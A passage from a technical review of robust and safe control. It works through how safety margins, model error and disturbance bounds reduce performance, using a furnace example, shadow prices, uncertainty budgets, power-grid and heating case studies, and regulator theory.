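System level synthesis offers the same freedom in another form. Suppose a single disturbance of 1 hits the furnace. With the usual feedback, the deviations that follow are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the corrections to the heat are −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and so on. Optimising the gain directly is hard because the deviations depend on powers of it. The planner instead treats the two sequences as the unknowns and requires each deviation to equal 0.9 times the previous deviation plus the correction made at that previous step. This condition is linear and the margins follow from the sizes of the terms, so a standard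 solver can find the best sequences, and the planner can recover the feedback rule from them. In this example, the deviations add up to 2 and the corrections to 0.8 in size, so errors of at most 0.1 require a margin of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and an input reserve of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, prove that disturbance feedback and system level synthesis can handle the same starting states when the model is exact and the only uncertainty is an additive disturbance. They also propose a simplified version in which the response to a disturbance depends only on how long ago it occurred. They compared this version with a fixed tube and full disturbance feedback on a system with two state variables and a horizon of ten steps. They chose the fixed tube's gain to make its margins as small as possible.

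| Method | What the planner optimises | Variables at horizon 10 | Variables at horizon 20 | Disturbance bound at which no plan exists | Average cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tube | The path | 33 | 63 | 0.13 | 30.44 | 6.9 ms |
| Simplified system level synthesis | The path and one response to all disturbances | 198 | 378 | 0.15 | 26.38 | 33.5 ms |
| Disturbance feedback | The path and a separate response to each disturbance | 363 | 1,323 | 0.16 | 24.61 | 53.2 ms |

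The costs are averages over 10,000 simulated runs with a disturbance bound of 0.05, well below the level at which any method fails. Even at this bound, the fixed tube's cost was 24% higher than that of disturbance feedback, while the simplified version's was 7% higher. As the bound rose, the share of permitted states from which the controller could start also fell faster for the fixed tube than for the simplified version.

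These results do not cover errors in the model. *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* compares eight methods on another system with two state variables. It first raises the error in one model coefficient from 0 to 0.5, then the disturbance bound from 0 to 0.6. The method it proposes and an earlier one from *Robust Model Predictive Control with Polytopic Model Uncertainty through System Level Synthesis* (Chen, Preciado and colleagues, 2022) both use system level synthesis. These two recovered a larger share of the feasible starting states than the other six, which were four tubes of adjustable size and the two methods by Bujarbaruah and colleagues. Their advantage was greatest when uncertainty was high.

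The methods ranked differently on computing time. At a horizon of ten steps, the two system level methods took 83 and 100 milliseconds per problem, the adjustable tubes took from 6 to 1,959, and the methods by Bujarbaruah and colleagues took 48 and 105. For a controller that must act within 10 milliseconds, the best choice may be a fast adjustable tube, even though it works from fewer starting states.

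The 2022 system level method generally recovered more starting states than the other one, but covering more states does not guarantee better performance from any given state. In 200 runs from one of those states, its average cost was 10% higher because it planned towards a fixed end time instead of always looking the same distance ahead.

System level synthesis does not guarantee a small margin either when the model is wrong. The planned responses then differ from the true ones, and the method needs a bound on the difference. Chen and colleagues found that an earlier, coarser bound recovered considerably fewer starting states than their own within the same framework. Bujarbaruah and colleagues found that their 2022 method had a region of starting states about 12 times as large as that of a controller using the coarser approach.

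The method in *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* optimises the feedback during operation, with a number of variables that grows only in proportion to the horizon. But the planner must solve a kind of optimisation problem that takes more computation, and the method bounds the state with ellipsoids, which adds some conservatism.

Almost all these comparisons use systems with two state variables. Chen and colleagues note that researchers who study disturbances and model errors together generally test on examples this small, and take this as a sign of how hard the problem is. The comparison would also be difficult on larger systems, because the time needed to compute the full set of feasible starting states grows exponentially with problem size.

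### The same margin in a safety filter

A safety filter can use the margin without planning a path. Suppose the furnace is at 0.9 and a learned policy outputs a heat of 0.15. The nominal model predicts a temperature of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.96, which is below the limit of 1. But the model's error could add 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the disturbance another 0.05, bringing the temperature to 1.055. The filter therefore caps the prediction at 1 − 0.095 = 0.905 and reduces the heat to 0.095, the closest safe value. At a temperature of 0.5, the margin would be only 0.075.

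Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, build such a filter for a system whose model the controller learns while running. At each step, the filter looks for the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies

prediction ≤ limit − (model term + noise term)

The model term is proportional to the combined size of the current state and the largest permitted input. It tends to zero as data accumulate, provided the inputs keep exploring the system in every direction. The noise term is √(2rn/δ), where r is an upper bound on the noise variance, n is the number of state variables and δ is the tolerated chance of a violation. More data about the model do not reduce this term.

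The noise term can be very conservative. With one state variable and δ = 1%, it is about 14 standard deviations of the noise if r is the true variance. Farokhi and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, for which 2.8 standard deviations would give the same protection. They later shrink the term by estimating the noise covariance from data.

Their guarantee covers only the next step, and only if the filter can find an input that meets the condition. For the furnace, such an input always exists, because even at a temperature of 1, turning off the heat keeps the next temperature at or below 0.95 + 0.05 = 1. The race-track car may have no safe input left, even if every earlier step passed the test.

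A filter for such a system also needs the terminal set. It allows a proposed action only if a plan with tightened limits leads from the resulting states to the terminal set. If the policy's next proposal fails this test, the filter can fall back on the rest of that plan.

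## Calculating the price of a margin from the model

An engineer who knows her safety margin can calculate how much it will reduce performance before the system runs. The most direct method is to solve the planning problem with and without the margin and compare the results. Shadow prices give an estimate from a single solution. She can also use them to identify which limit causes the loss and to estimate how much a better model would improve performance.

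### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable value falls as the limit moves inward. Most optimisation software calculates this rate, also called the Lagrange multiplier, along with the plan. The furnace earns 100 times its target, and every 0.01 of margin lowers the target by 0.01. The shadow price of its upper limit is therefore 100, and each 0.01 of margin reduces earnings by 1.

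A limit that does not restrict the plan has a shadow price of zero, which means that small changes to the limit do not reduce performance, though large ones may be impossible. With a target of 0.8, the furnace never cools below 0.6, so the engineer could raise its lower limit from 0 to 0.6 without losing performance. With a lower limit of 0.61, however, no target would keep a margin of 0.2 from both limits.

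For convex problems, the shadow price gives a bound that holds for margins of any size. In a convex problem, the midpoint between any two permitted plans is also permitted and earns at least the average of what they earn. Suppose the engineer chooses a plan z to maximise its value J(z), while each limit i requires

g_i(z) ≤ b_i − s_i

where s_i is the margin. Let V(s) be the best value she can achieve with margins s, and V(0) the best value without them. If the problem is convex and some plan satisfies every limit with room to spare, there are shadow prices λ_i, none of them negative, such that every plan z satisfies

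J(z) − Σ λ_i · (g_i(z) − b_i) ≤ V(0)

In other words, if she had to pay λ_i for each unit by which a plan crosses limit i, and received λ_i for each unit it leaves unused, no plan would earn more than V(0). A plan that keeps the margins leaves at least s_i unused at each limit, so its value is at most V(0) − Σ λ_i s_i. Therefore

V(0) − V(s) ≥ Σ λ_i s_i

The performance loss from the margins is at least the sum, over all limits, of each margin times its shadow price in the solution without margins. The same argument, starting from the solution with margins, shows that the loss is at most the same sum calculated with that solution's shadow prices. Solving both problems therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the loss.

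The two estimates are equal for the furnace because its earnings rise linearly. They would differ if a hotter furnace wasted more fuel, so that it earned 150z − 50z². It would still earn 100 at the limit, but the shadow price there would be 50, which gives a lower estimate of 10 for a margin of 0.2. At a target of 0.8, the shadow price would be 70, which gives an upper estimate of 14. The furnace would earn 88 at that target, so the margin would actually cost 12.

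The bound can fail when the problem is not convex. Suppose each metre of clearance from a parked van delays a car by two seconds, and a detour down a side street delays it by three. For a clearance of 2.5 metres, the shadow price implies a delay of five seconds, but the car can take the side street and lose only three. Planning with a nonlinear learned model is usually a non-convex problem, so its shadow prices are reliable only for small margins.

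### The price of model error and of data

The furnace's margin is (ε + 0.05) / 0.5, where ε is the largest possible model error. Each 0.01 of model error adds 0.02 to the margin and 2 to the cost. The price of model error is the shadow price of the limit multiplied by the rate at which the margin grows with the error, which here is 100 × 2 = 200. Faster feedback lowers this price. If the controller corrected the whole deviation at each step, 0.01 of model error would add only 1 to the cost.

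This price makes it possible to put a value on data. Earnings are

100 − 100 · (ε + 0.05) / 0.5 = 90 − 200ε

If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as it is for least squares, quadrupling the data halves the error.

| Amount of data | Model error | Margin | Earnings | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.05 | 0.2 | 80 | |
| 4× | 0.025 | 0.15 | 85 | 5 |
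| 16× | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 87.5 | 2.5 |
| 64× | 0.00625 | 0.1125 | 88.75 | 1.25 |

More data cannot raise earnings above 90, because the rest of the margin covers the disturbance. With set-membership estimation, where the error can shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of data, the first fourfold increase would already raise earnings to 87.5.

Suppose the original estimate came from 100 readings. With n readings, the furnace earns 90 − 100/√n per step, and one more reading adds about 50/n^1.5 to every later step. That is 0.05 at 100 readings and 0.00625 at 400. If the furnace will run for another 1,600 steps, the reading after the 400th is worth 0.00625 × 1,600 = 10. If each reading costs the engineer 10, including any earnings lost while taking it, she should therefore stop at about 400. If eight times as many steps remained, she should collect about four times as many readings.

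This calculation assumes that the original bound on the error was correct. If new data show that the bound was too small, the target has to fall. The lower target reduces the calculated earnings but may save the furnace, a benefit that the price leaves out.

### The back-off method

Process engineers have calculated the cost of back-off since around 1990. In the simplest case, the margin equals the largest measurement error. In *Selection of Controlled Variables and Robust Setpoints*, Govatsmark and Skogestad give the example of a vessel with a pressure limit of 10 bar. Because the gauge may be wrong by 0.2 bar, the operator has to run the vessel at 9.8 bar.

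When disturbances keep the plant moving, the margin also depends on the controller. The method in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* therefore chooses the operating point and the feedback together. It starts from the most profitable steady state and approximates the plant around it with a linear model. For any feedback gain, this model gives the standard deviation of each limited variable under random Gaussian disturbances. The back-off from a limit has to be at least

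back-off = α · standard deviation

where the engineer chooses α according to the confidence she needs. The lost profit is approximately the sum of each back-off multiplied by its shadow price, plus a quadratic penalty for moving inputs that are not at a limit.

Minimising this loss directly is a hard, non-convex problem, so the method alternates between two easier ones. It first finds the feedback that makes the variables fluctuate least, then the most profitable operating point that leaves enough room for those fluctuations. The method recalculates the feedback to allow more fluctuation in the variables that have room for it, and repeats both steps until the operating point stops changing.

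The researchers applied it to a simulated evaporator that concentrates a liquid product. The product concentration had to be at least 35%, and steam pressure could not exceed 400 kPa. At the best steady state, both limits were active and the profit was $693.41 an hour. The shadow price of the concentration limit was $229.36 an hour per percentage point. The feed and temperatures varied, and the researchers set the back-off at two standard deviations.

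| Operation | Product concentration | Back-off × shadow price | Lost profit per hour | Remaining profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best steady state, no disturbances | 35.00% | $0 | $0 | $693.41 |
| With feedback | 35.26% | $60 | $58.65 | $634.76 |
| Without feedback | 39.75% | $1,089 | $1,108.33 | −$414.92 |

Without feedback, the margin alone makes a profitable plant lose money. The product of back-off and shadow price matches the loss to within rounding with feedback but is about $19 too low without it, and the quadratic penalty accounts for nearly all of that difference. The loss figures come from this approximation of the plant's economics, so the agreement does not show that a real evaporator would lose the same amount.

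The quadratic penalty also keeps the method from applying its prices too far from the starting point. Without it, the calculation reduced the cooling water flow from 231 kilograms a minute to 0.01, which the researchers call unrealistic.

Shadow prices also determine which limits the design backs away from. In a second simulation, a furnace heating a reactor's feed had three active limits: the feed rate, a temperature and the carbon monoxide concentration. The method kept the valuable feed rate at its limit. It moved the temperature by about 1.5 degrees and the carbon monoxide from 70 to 90 parts per million. Together, these two changes cost only $3.93 a day.

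Limits on inputs also affect the back-off, because they restrict how strongly the controller can respond. In a third example, a controller held a weight on a spring as close as possible to an upper limit, with a back-off of 0.36 metres. Raising the maximum force from 15 to 18 newtons reduced the back-off to 0.17 metres. For such a system, a stronger motor may help more than a better model.

Govatsmark and Skogestad found that the loss can depend even more on which variables the controller holds constant. They simulated a reactor and a distillation column that returns unreacted material to the reactor. The product could contain at most 1.05% impurity, but the analyser might be wrong by 0.25 percentage points, so the set point was 0.8%, which takes more energy to reach. Even if operators recalculated the best settings for every disturbance, the plant would use 5.16% more energy on average than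 it would without measurement errors.

Holding the composition of the recycled stream constant raised this figure only to 5.22%. Holding a flow in the recycle loop constant, a common rule of thumb, made operation infeasible in some conditions. With a set point chosen to work in all conditions, the average loss was 7.51%. If the plant instead kept the original set point and changed it only when the plant would otherwise violate a limit, the loss rose to 26.90%, because these corrections did not account for the loss they caused.

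### The budget of uncertainty

A limit may depend on many uncertain numbers, and a worst-case margin assumes that all of them take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the designer assume that only some of them do. Their method applies to linear limits of the form

a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + … + a_n·x_n ≤ b

where the x_j are decisions and each coefficient a_j may differ from its nominal value by up to d_j. Full protection requires a margin equal to the sum of all the terms d_j·|x_j|. With a budget of Γ, the margin is the sum of only the Γ largest terms. A budget of 0 gives the nominal design and a budget of n gives full protection. The optimisation problem remains linear, so large problems are still practical to solve.

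If no more than Γ coefficients deviate, the limit holds with certainty. If more do, it may still hold, because some deviations are favourable and cancel others. To calculate how likely a violation is, let η_j be the deviation of coefficient j as a fraction of its maximum, and suppose that every coefficient has the same effect on the limit. A violation then requires the sum of the η_j to exceed Γ. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality gives

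P(Σ η_j ≥ Γ) ≤ E[exp(θ · Σ η_j)] / exp(θΓ)

If the deviations are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one for each coefficient. If they are also symmetric, each factor is at most exp(θ²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). This is smallest at θ = Γ/n, where it equals

exp(−Γ² / 2n)

For a 1% chance of violation with 200 coefficients, the budget is

Γ = √(2 · 200 · ln 100) ≈ 42.9

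Bertsimas and Sim prove that this bound also holds when the coefficients have different effects. They then derive a sharper one, which is exact in some cases where every deviation is equally likely to be +1 or −1. For a 1% chance of violation, the two bounds give these budgets:

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget, simple bound | Budget, sharper bound | Sharper budget as a share of all coefficients |
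|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With only five coefficients, the budget has to cover all of them, because five coin flips all come up heads about 3% of the time. With more coefficients, the necessary budget grows roughly with the square root of their number, so it becomes a smaller share of the total.

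The experiments show the same pattern. In one, the task was to choose the most valuable load for a vehicle from 200 items whose weights could each be wrong by 10%. The best load was worth 5,592 without protection against these errors and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. A budget of 36.8 limited the chance of overloading to 0.57% and reduced the value by only 1.54%.

Another test used PILOT4, a standard linear optimisation problem with at most 29 uncertain coefficients in any one limit. With so few uncertain coefficients, a budget recovers little of the lost performance. Full protection made the optimum 7.11% worse, and accepting about a 2.3% chance of violating a limit still made it 6.90% worse.

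The researchers also derive a shadow price for the budget itself, which is the shadow price of the limit multiplied by the margin that one more unit of budget adds. In the loading problem, each additional unit of budget reduced the value by about 2.2 over most of the range, but the protection it added varied far more. Increasing the budget from 25.5 to 36.8 lowered the bound on the chance of overloading from 4.2% to 0.57%, while an increase of the same size from 104.7 lowered a chance that was already below one in a trillion.

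A larger budget can also change the solution abruptly. In a portfolio of 150 stocks with independent returns, the method spread the money over all of them at a budget of 40, for an expected return of 16.8%. Above a budget of about 41, it put everything into the single stock with the best worst-case return. In 10,000 simulations, raising the budget from 40 to 45 increased the lowest return from 12.5% to 12.7%, but the expected return fell to 15.0% and the standard deviation of returns nearly doubled.

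### When errors are correlated

These probabilities hold only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that one cause, such as a miscalibrated scale, shifts all 200 coefficients together, with equal effects. A budget of 33.9 then covers only 17% of the largest possible total effect. If the common error is equally likely to take any value in its range, the limit is exceeded about 42% of the time instead of 1%.

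Bertsimas and Sim handle this case by budgeting for the independent causes instead of the coefficients. If five independent causes drive all 200 coefficients, the table's first row applies, and a 1% guarantee requires full protection against all five.

Errors in a learned model often have common causes, because every prediction depends on the same training data and fitted parameters. The furnace's parameter *a* is the same at every step and so counts as one cause. A budget can therefore reduce only the part of the margin that covers the disturbances.

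### Where more margin stops buying safety

A trade-off curve shows how much performance is lost at each level of safety. To draw one, the engineer solves the planning problem for a series of margins and simulates each plan on disturbances she did not use to design it. She plots average performance against the frequency of violations and discards any plan that is worse than another on both measures. For two neighbouring plans, she then divides the performance lost by the number of violations avoided to get the loss per violation avoided. The larger margin is worthwhile if a violation would do more harm than that loss.

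In *Robust AC Optimal Power Flow with Robust Convex Restriction*, Lee, Turitsyn and colleagues (2020) studied this trade-off for simulated power grids. Their method chooses generator settings that meet demand cheaply and keep voltages and line flows within limits for every demand in an uncertainty set. On a network with nine connection points, the cheapest nominal plan cost $5,296.69 an hour and violated a limit in 55.18% of 10,000 random samples. A plan with a margin cost $46.30 an hour more, or 0.87%, and violated a limit in 0.13% of samples. The plan with the largest margin they could find cost another $40.97 an hour and could have prevented violations in at most the remaining 0.13%.

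On a network with 118 connection points, a plan that cost 0.24% more than the nominal one avoided violations with 99% probability. In a separate test on the same network, a smaller margin added 0.05% to the cost. The plan with that margin violated a limit in 12.89% of samples, while the nominal plan violated one in every sample.

These low prices also limit how much the method's own approximations can add to a plan's cost. No plan that withstands the whole uncertainty set can have a lower cost than the best nominal plan. So if the nominal plan truly has the lowest nominal cost, a robust plan whose worst-case cost is 1% above that is at most 1% worse than the best robust plan.

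The curve is steeper in *Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units via Affinely Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Zugno, Morales and Madsen, 2015), which plans a day of heat and electricity production using data from Copenhagen. The uncertainty set limits how far heat demand can deviate from the forecast in any hour, measured in standard deviations, and a budget limits the total deviation over the day. The table gives the results for a winter day with the smallest budget used in the paper. The last column divides the profit lost relative to the row above by the reduction in average unserved heat.

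| Largest hourly deviation covered | Average profit | Average unserved heat | Worst unserved heat | Price of each MWh avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €455,816 | 69.52 MWh | 745.78 MWh | |
| 2.0 standard deviations | €449,301 | 7.88 MWh | 329.38 MWh | €106 |
| 2.4 standard deviations | €443,474 | 0.51 MWh | 127.20 MWh | €791 |
| 2.8 standard deviations | €432,708 | 0.05 MWh | 16.59 MWh | about €23,000 |
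| 3.2 standard deviations | €419,282 | 0 MWh | 0 MWh | about €270,000 |

The backup boiler uses about €102 of fuel per MWh of heat, so most of the first €106 may be the cost of producing heat that the nominal plan failed to deliver. The last step costs €13,426 and removes an average of 0.05 MWh. Zugno and colleagues see no need to go much beyond three standard deviations. An operator who values a missing MWh at €10,000 would stop at 2.4 standard deviations. The figures for the widest margins are the least certain, because shortages at those margins appear in very few of the simulated scenarios.

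The best margin also varies with the season. In the simulations, a margin of two standard deviations was enough to eliminate unserved heat on a summer day, but a spring day required four. An operator who applied the winter margin all year would lose profit in summer with no measurable gain in safety.

A trade-off curve also describes only one design method. On the winter day, a plan optimised for average profit over 100 sampled scenarios earned €448,946 and left an average of 2.13 MWh unserved. The robust plan with the next-lower profit earned €446,337 and left 3.38 MWh unserved. The researchers attribute the scenario-based plan's advantage partly to their simulation, which favoured that method by letting every plan adjust with knowledge of later demand.

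### Choosing the shape of an uncertainty set

Two uncertainty sets that reduce average performance equally may protect against different errors. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) compares sets of probability distributions by what each one protects. A decision's worst-case sensitivity is the initial rate at which its worst-case expected cost rises as the set grows around a nominal distribution. Plotting expected cost against this sensitivity for sets of increasing size gives a mean–sensitivity frontier. This is a trade-off curve for errors in the assumed distribution that uses sensitivity instead of the frequency of violations.

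The shape of the set determines what the sensitivity measures. For a common family that includes the modified chi-squared set, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For sets based on total variation, which limit how much probability can move between outcomes, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest cost. For a set that the researchers call "budgeted", which is unrelated to Bertsimas and Sim's budgeted set, it is the difference between the average and the lowest cost, so it does not measure how bad the worst outcomes are.

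They demonstrate the consequences with a shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand, which is usually low but occasionally very high. Unmet demand incurs a penalty. The nominal solution is to order 24 units. With a chi-squared set the shop orders 44, which reduces the losses from high demand. With the "budgeted" set it orders 18, which makes those losses larger than under the nominal solution. The researchers therefore recommend first looking at the distribution of the nominal solution's costs, then choosing a set that reduces the part that causes concern.

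The frontier then helps to choose the size of the set. With a small chi-squared set, sensitivity fell from 211 to 190, but expected profit also fell by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. When robustness reduces profit this much, changing the system may be better than changing the size of the set. Gotoh and colleagues let the shop buy the right to return unsold stock, which pays out when demand is low. For an order of 44 units, this reduced sensitivity from 186 to 178 and left expected profit unchanged at 3.3. They priced the right at its expected payout, but a real supplier would probably charge more.

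## How fast the cost grows with model error

The furnace loses 2 for every 0.01 of model error, whether the error is large or small. Other systems lose almost nothing to a small error but become unstable with a large one. Which pattern a system follows depends mainly on whether its best operating point lies at a limit. Researchers have proved the most about the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with no limits.

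### A regulator with a wrong model

In the linear quadratic regulator, the state follows

x_next = A·x + B·u + w

where w is random noise and the matrices A and B describe the dynamics. The controller has to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the penalty for deviations from zero, and R sets the penalty for effort. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the best controller, which has the form u = K·x, by solving an equation known as the Riccati equation.

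*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes certainty equivalence, which means calculating K as if the estimates of A and B were exact and then using it on the true system. If both estimates are wrong by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the resulting cost exceeds the optimum by at most C·ε², where C depends on the system. The corresponding bound for an earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues is proportional to ε. With N samples, the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data would divide the quadratic bound by 100 and the linear one by only 10.

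The condition that ε be small enough matters a great deal. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with one state, where a = 1.05, b = 1, and the penalties are 1 for the state and 1,000 for the input. Left alone, a deviation grows by 5% per step. Because effort is expensive, the best controller removes only about 11 percentage points per step. If the engineer knows b but underestimates a, her controller is too weak:

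| Estimate of a | Error | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 1.045 | 0.005 | 0.8% |
| 1.04 | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| 1.03 | 0.02 | 26% |
| 1.02 | 0.03 | 193% |
| 1.01 | 0.04 | Unbounded |

At first, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Then the loss grows faster, and at an error of about 0.034 the system becomes unstable. With the estimate of 1.01, the controller removes only 4.24 percentage points per step, less than the 5% growth.

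An exact formula for the loss, which Mania and colleagues use in their proof, accounts for both stages. With one state and one input it is

J(k) − J(k*) = σ² / (1 − (a + bk)²) · (r + b²P) · (k − k*)²

Here k* is the best feedback gain, σ² is the noise variance, r is the penalty on the input and P is the solution of the Riccati equation. A small model error changes the gain in proportion to the error, and the last factor squares that change. The first factor is the variance of the state, which grows without limit as a + bk approaches 1, where the feedback barely keeps the system stable.

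The proven guarantees cover a much smaller range of errors than the controller can tolerate. In this example, the quadratic guarantee applies only to errors up to about 0.0005, and the linear guarantee for the robust controller applies up to about 0.01. At an error of 0.01, the linear guarantee's leading term allows a loss of twice the optimal cost, whereas certainty equivalence loses 3.9%. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so comparing them does not show which controller performs better. However, Mania and colleagues point out that Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments: certainty equivalence needed more accurate estimates to be stable, but performed better once it had them.

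### Does a robust design really do worse?

Fujinami and colleagues prove that a robust controller can also have a loss that shrinks as 1/N, which corresponds to quadratic growth in the model error. Robustness to model error therefore does not by itself make the loss grow linearly. Their controller considers every model in a confidence region and minimises the largest gap between its cost on a model and the best possible cost on that model. Robust designs more commonly minimise the worst-case cost itself, so the result does not show that every robust controller has quadratic loss.

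The one-state example suggests why. Suppose the estimate of 1.05 is correct, but the engineer allows for an error of δ and designs her controller for a = 1.05 + δ, the value that needs the strongest feedback. She loses 0.6% for δ = 0.005 and 2.2% for δ = 0.01. Doubling the allowance almost quadruples the loss because the gain changes in proportion to δ, and the loss grows with the square of that change, as it does for any other error in the gain.

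Now suppose her estimate is 1.01 and she allows for an error of 0.08. Designing for 1.09 makes the cost 21% higher than the optimum, while designing for 1.01 would make the system unstable. For this system, the robust design is slightly worse when the estimate is accurate and far better when it is poor.

The remaining disadvantage may grow with the number of unknown parameters. In the bound for certainty equivalence, the leading term adds up the effects of the errors in all parameters. The bound for the robust controller takes the largest effect and multiplies it by the number of parameters. A system with three states and three inputs has 18 unknown coefficients. The robust term would be about 18 times as large, apart from constant factors, if only one coefficient affected performance, and the same size if all of them mattered equally. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on the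 rate of certainty equivalence as data accumulate. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the robust controller cannot match that rate, but they have no lower bound to prove it.

Their experiments support the conjecture. The researchers estimated a system with three states from varying amounts of data and repeated the test with 500 random seeds. They also tested domain randomisation, which minimises the average cost over many plausible models and is common in robotics. Robust control and domain randomisation both stabilised the system with less data than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence's rate of improvement. Domain randomisation may therefore combine the advantages of the other two methods, although the researchers could not prove its advantage when data is scarce.

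These theorems are not much help in deciding how much data is enough. For the one-state example, a general theorem guarantees that one controller can stabilise every system whose value of a is within 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the true value. Fujinami and colleagues show by direct calculation that this distance can be 0.75.

### Why the loss is linear at a limit

The regulator's loss is quadratic in the model error because its cost is smooth and its optimum is not at a limit. The slope of the cost is zero at such an optimum, so a small step in any direction changes the cost only through the curvature. An active limit has a positive shadow price, which means the slope there is not zero. The safety margin grows in proportion to the model error, and each unit of margin raises the cost by the shadow price, so the loss from the margin grows linearly with the error.

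The furnace's losses can grow linearly or quadratically with model error, depending on how earnings vary with the target. With the usual feedback, the highest safe target is 0.9 − 2ε, where ε is the largest model error. If earnings are 100 times the target, the loss from model error is 200ε. If very hot batches spoil, so that earnings are 100 − 250(z − 0.9)² at a target of z, the best target is 0.9 and running at 0.9 − 2ε loses 1,000ε².

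| Largest model error | Loss if hotter is always better | Loss if 0.9 is the best target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 |

The margin is the same in both columns and determines the target in both cases, but in the second case the shadow price is zero when the model is exact. If the best target were 0.8, an error of up to 0.05 would not reduce performance, because the margin would still leave that target available.

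Results for regulators with limits are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Schiffer and Janson's bound on the total regret of their safe learning controller grows roughly as √T over T steps. If the model error after t steps is about 1/√t and the loss at each step is proportional to that error, the losses add up to about 2√T. If each loss were proportional to the squared error, the total would be only about ln T. The bound therefore grows at about the rate that linear losses would produce, but it is an upper bound, so the actual losses could be smaller.

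Collecting data can reduce performance, which complicates the comparison. Mania and colleagues also obtain a regret of about √T for the regulator without limits, where the loss is quadratic in the model error. Their controller learns by adding random inputs, which reduce performance. The best compromise between learning and performance gives a regret of √T if the loss is quadratic and T^(2/3) if it is linear. Schiffer and Janson's controller may avoid the T^(2/3) rate because large noise often forces it to make corrections near the limits, which provide informative data.

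Random disturbances have a similar effect. Messerer and colleagues showed that in smooth problems without constraints, ignoring noise of size σ changes a planner's decisions by an amount proportional to σ². Near a smooth optimum, the loss grows with the square of that change, so it is proportional to σ⁴. At an active limit, however, a planner that must avoid violations needs a margin proportional to σ.

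### The cost of protection against an adversary

A designer can also ask how much performance protection sacrifices when nothing goes wrong. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, add an adversary to the regulator. At each step the adversary sees the state, the input and the random noise, then adds the disturbance that maximizes the harm minus a penalty of γ² times the disturbance's squared size. A small γ penalizes large disturbances only lightly, which forces the controller to be more robust. As γ grows, the controller approaches the ordinary regulator.

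The researchers then remove the adversary and measure how much more the robust controller costs than the ordinary one. When γ is large enough, this gap lies between two bounds of the form

lower bound ∝ σ² · η² / γ⁴

upper bound ∝ σ² / (ν · γ⁴)

Each symbol has a physical meaning:

- σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise. Doubling the typical size of the noise quadruples both bounds.
- ν measures how easily the inputs can steer the system in the direction where they have the least effect. A system that is hard to steer has a small ν and may lose a lot.
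- η measures how far disturbances can push the system, under the ordinary controller, in the direction where it is most exposed. A system with a large η must lose a lot.
- γ is the robustness level. Halving it, which demands more robustness, multiplies both bounds by about 16.

The fourth power of γ is the same quadratic growth in a different form. Lee and colleagues show that, without random noise, the worst adversary has the same effect as an error in the model's coefficients. For large γ this equivalent error is proportional to 1/γ², and its square is 1/γ⁴. A system with one state that follows x_next = x + u, with equal penalties on state and input, gives these values:

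| γ | Equivalent increase in both coefficients | Extra cost without the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 0.009% |

For this system, protecting against an 11% error in both coefficients adds almost nothing to the cost. The extra cost approaches 24% as γ falls towards about 1.41, below which no controller can provide the required protection.

Safety margins reduce performance more on systems that are harder to steer. Lee and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with a position and a velocity, where a parameter ρ sets how strongly the velocity changes the position. The input acts only on the velocity, so a small ρ makes the position hard to control. As they reduced ρ from 1.2 to 0.3, the performance gap between the robust and the ordinary controller widened steadily. A larger ρ did not always lower the total cost, however, because it also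 amplifies disturbances.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to controllers that cannot measure the whole state. The gap also grows when the measurements provide little information about the state, and poor steering and poor measurement worsen each other's effects. The bounds are more accurate about these trends than about the actual losses. In a one-variable state estimation test, the lower bound closely followed the true gap, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high.

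The robust controller can even have a lower cost than the ordinary one if the nominal model is wrong. In the 2023 paper, controllers designed with a linear model had to balance a simulated pole with nonlinear dynamics. A camera tracked one point on the pole, and the only disturbance was slight random noise. The robust controller performed much better for all three positions of the tracked point, and its advantage grew as the point moved down the pole and gave less information about the pole's angle. On the nominal model, the ordinary controller would have had the lower cost by definition.

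The cost also depends on the type of disturbance. In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under random noise with an average of zero, the ordinary regulator was best and the adversarially robust controller came close. When the average drifted slowly up and down, the adversarially robust controller had the lowest cost, although it was not designed for that disturbance.

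### How the planning horizon changes the loss

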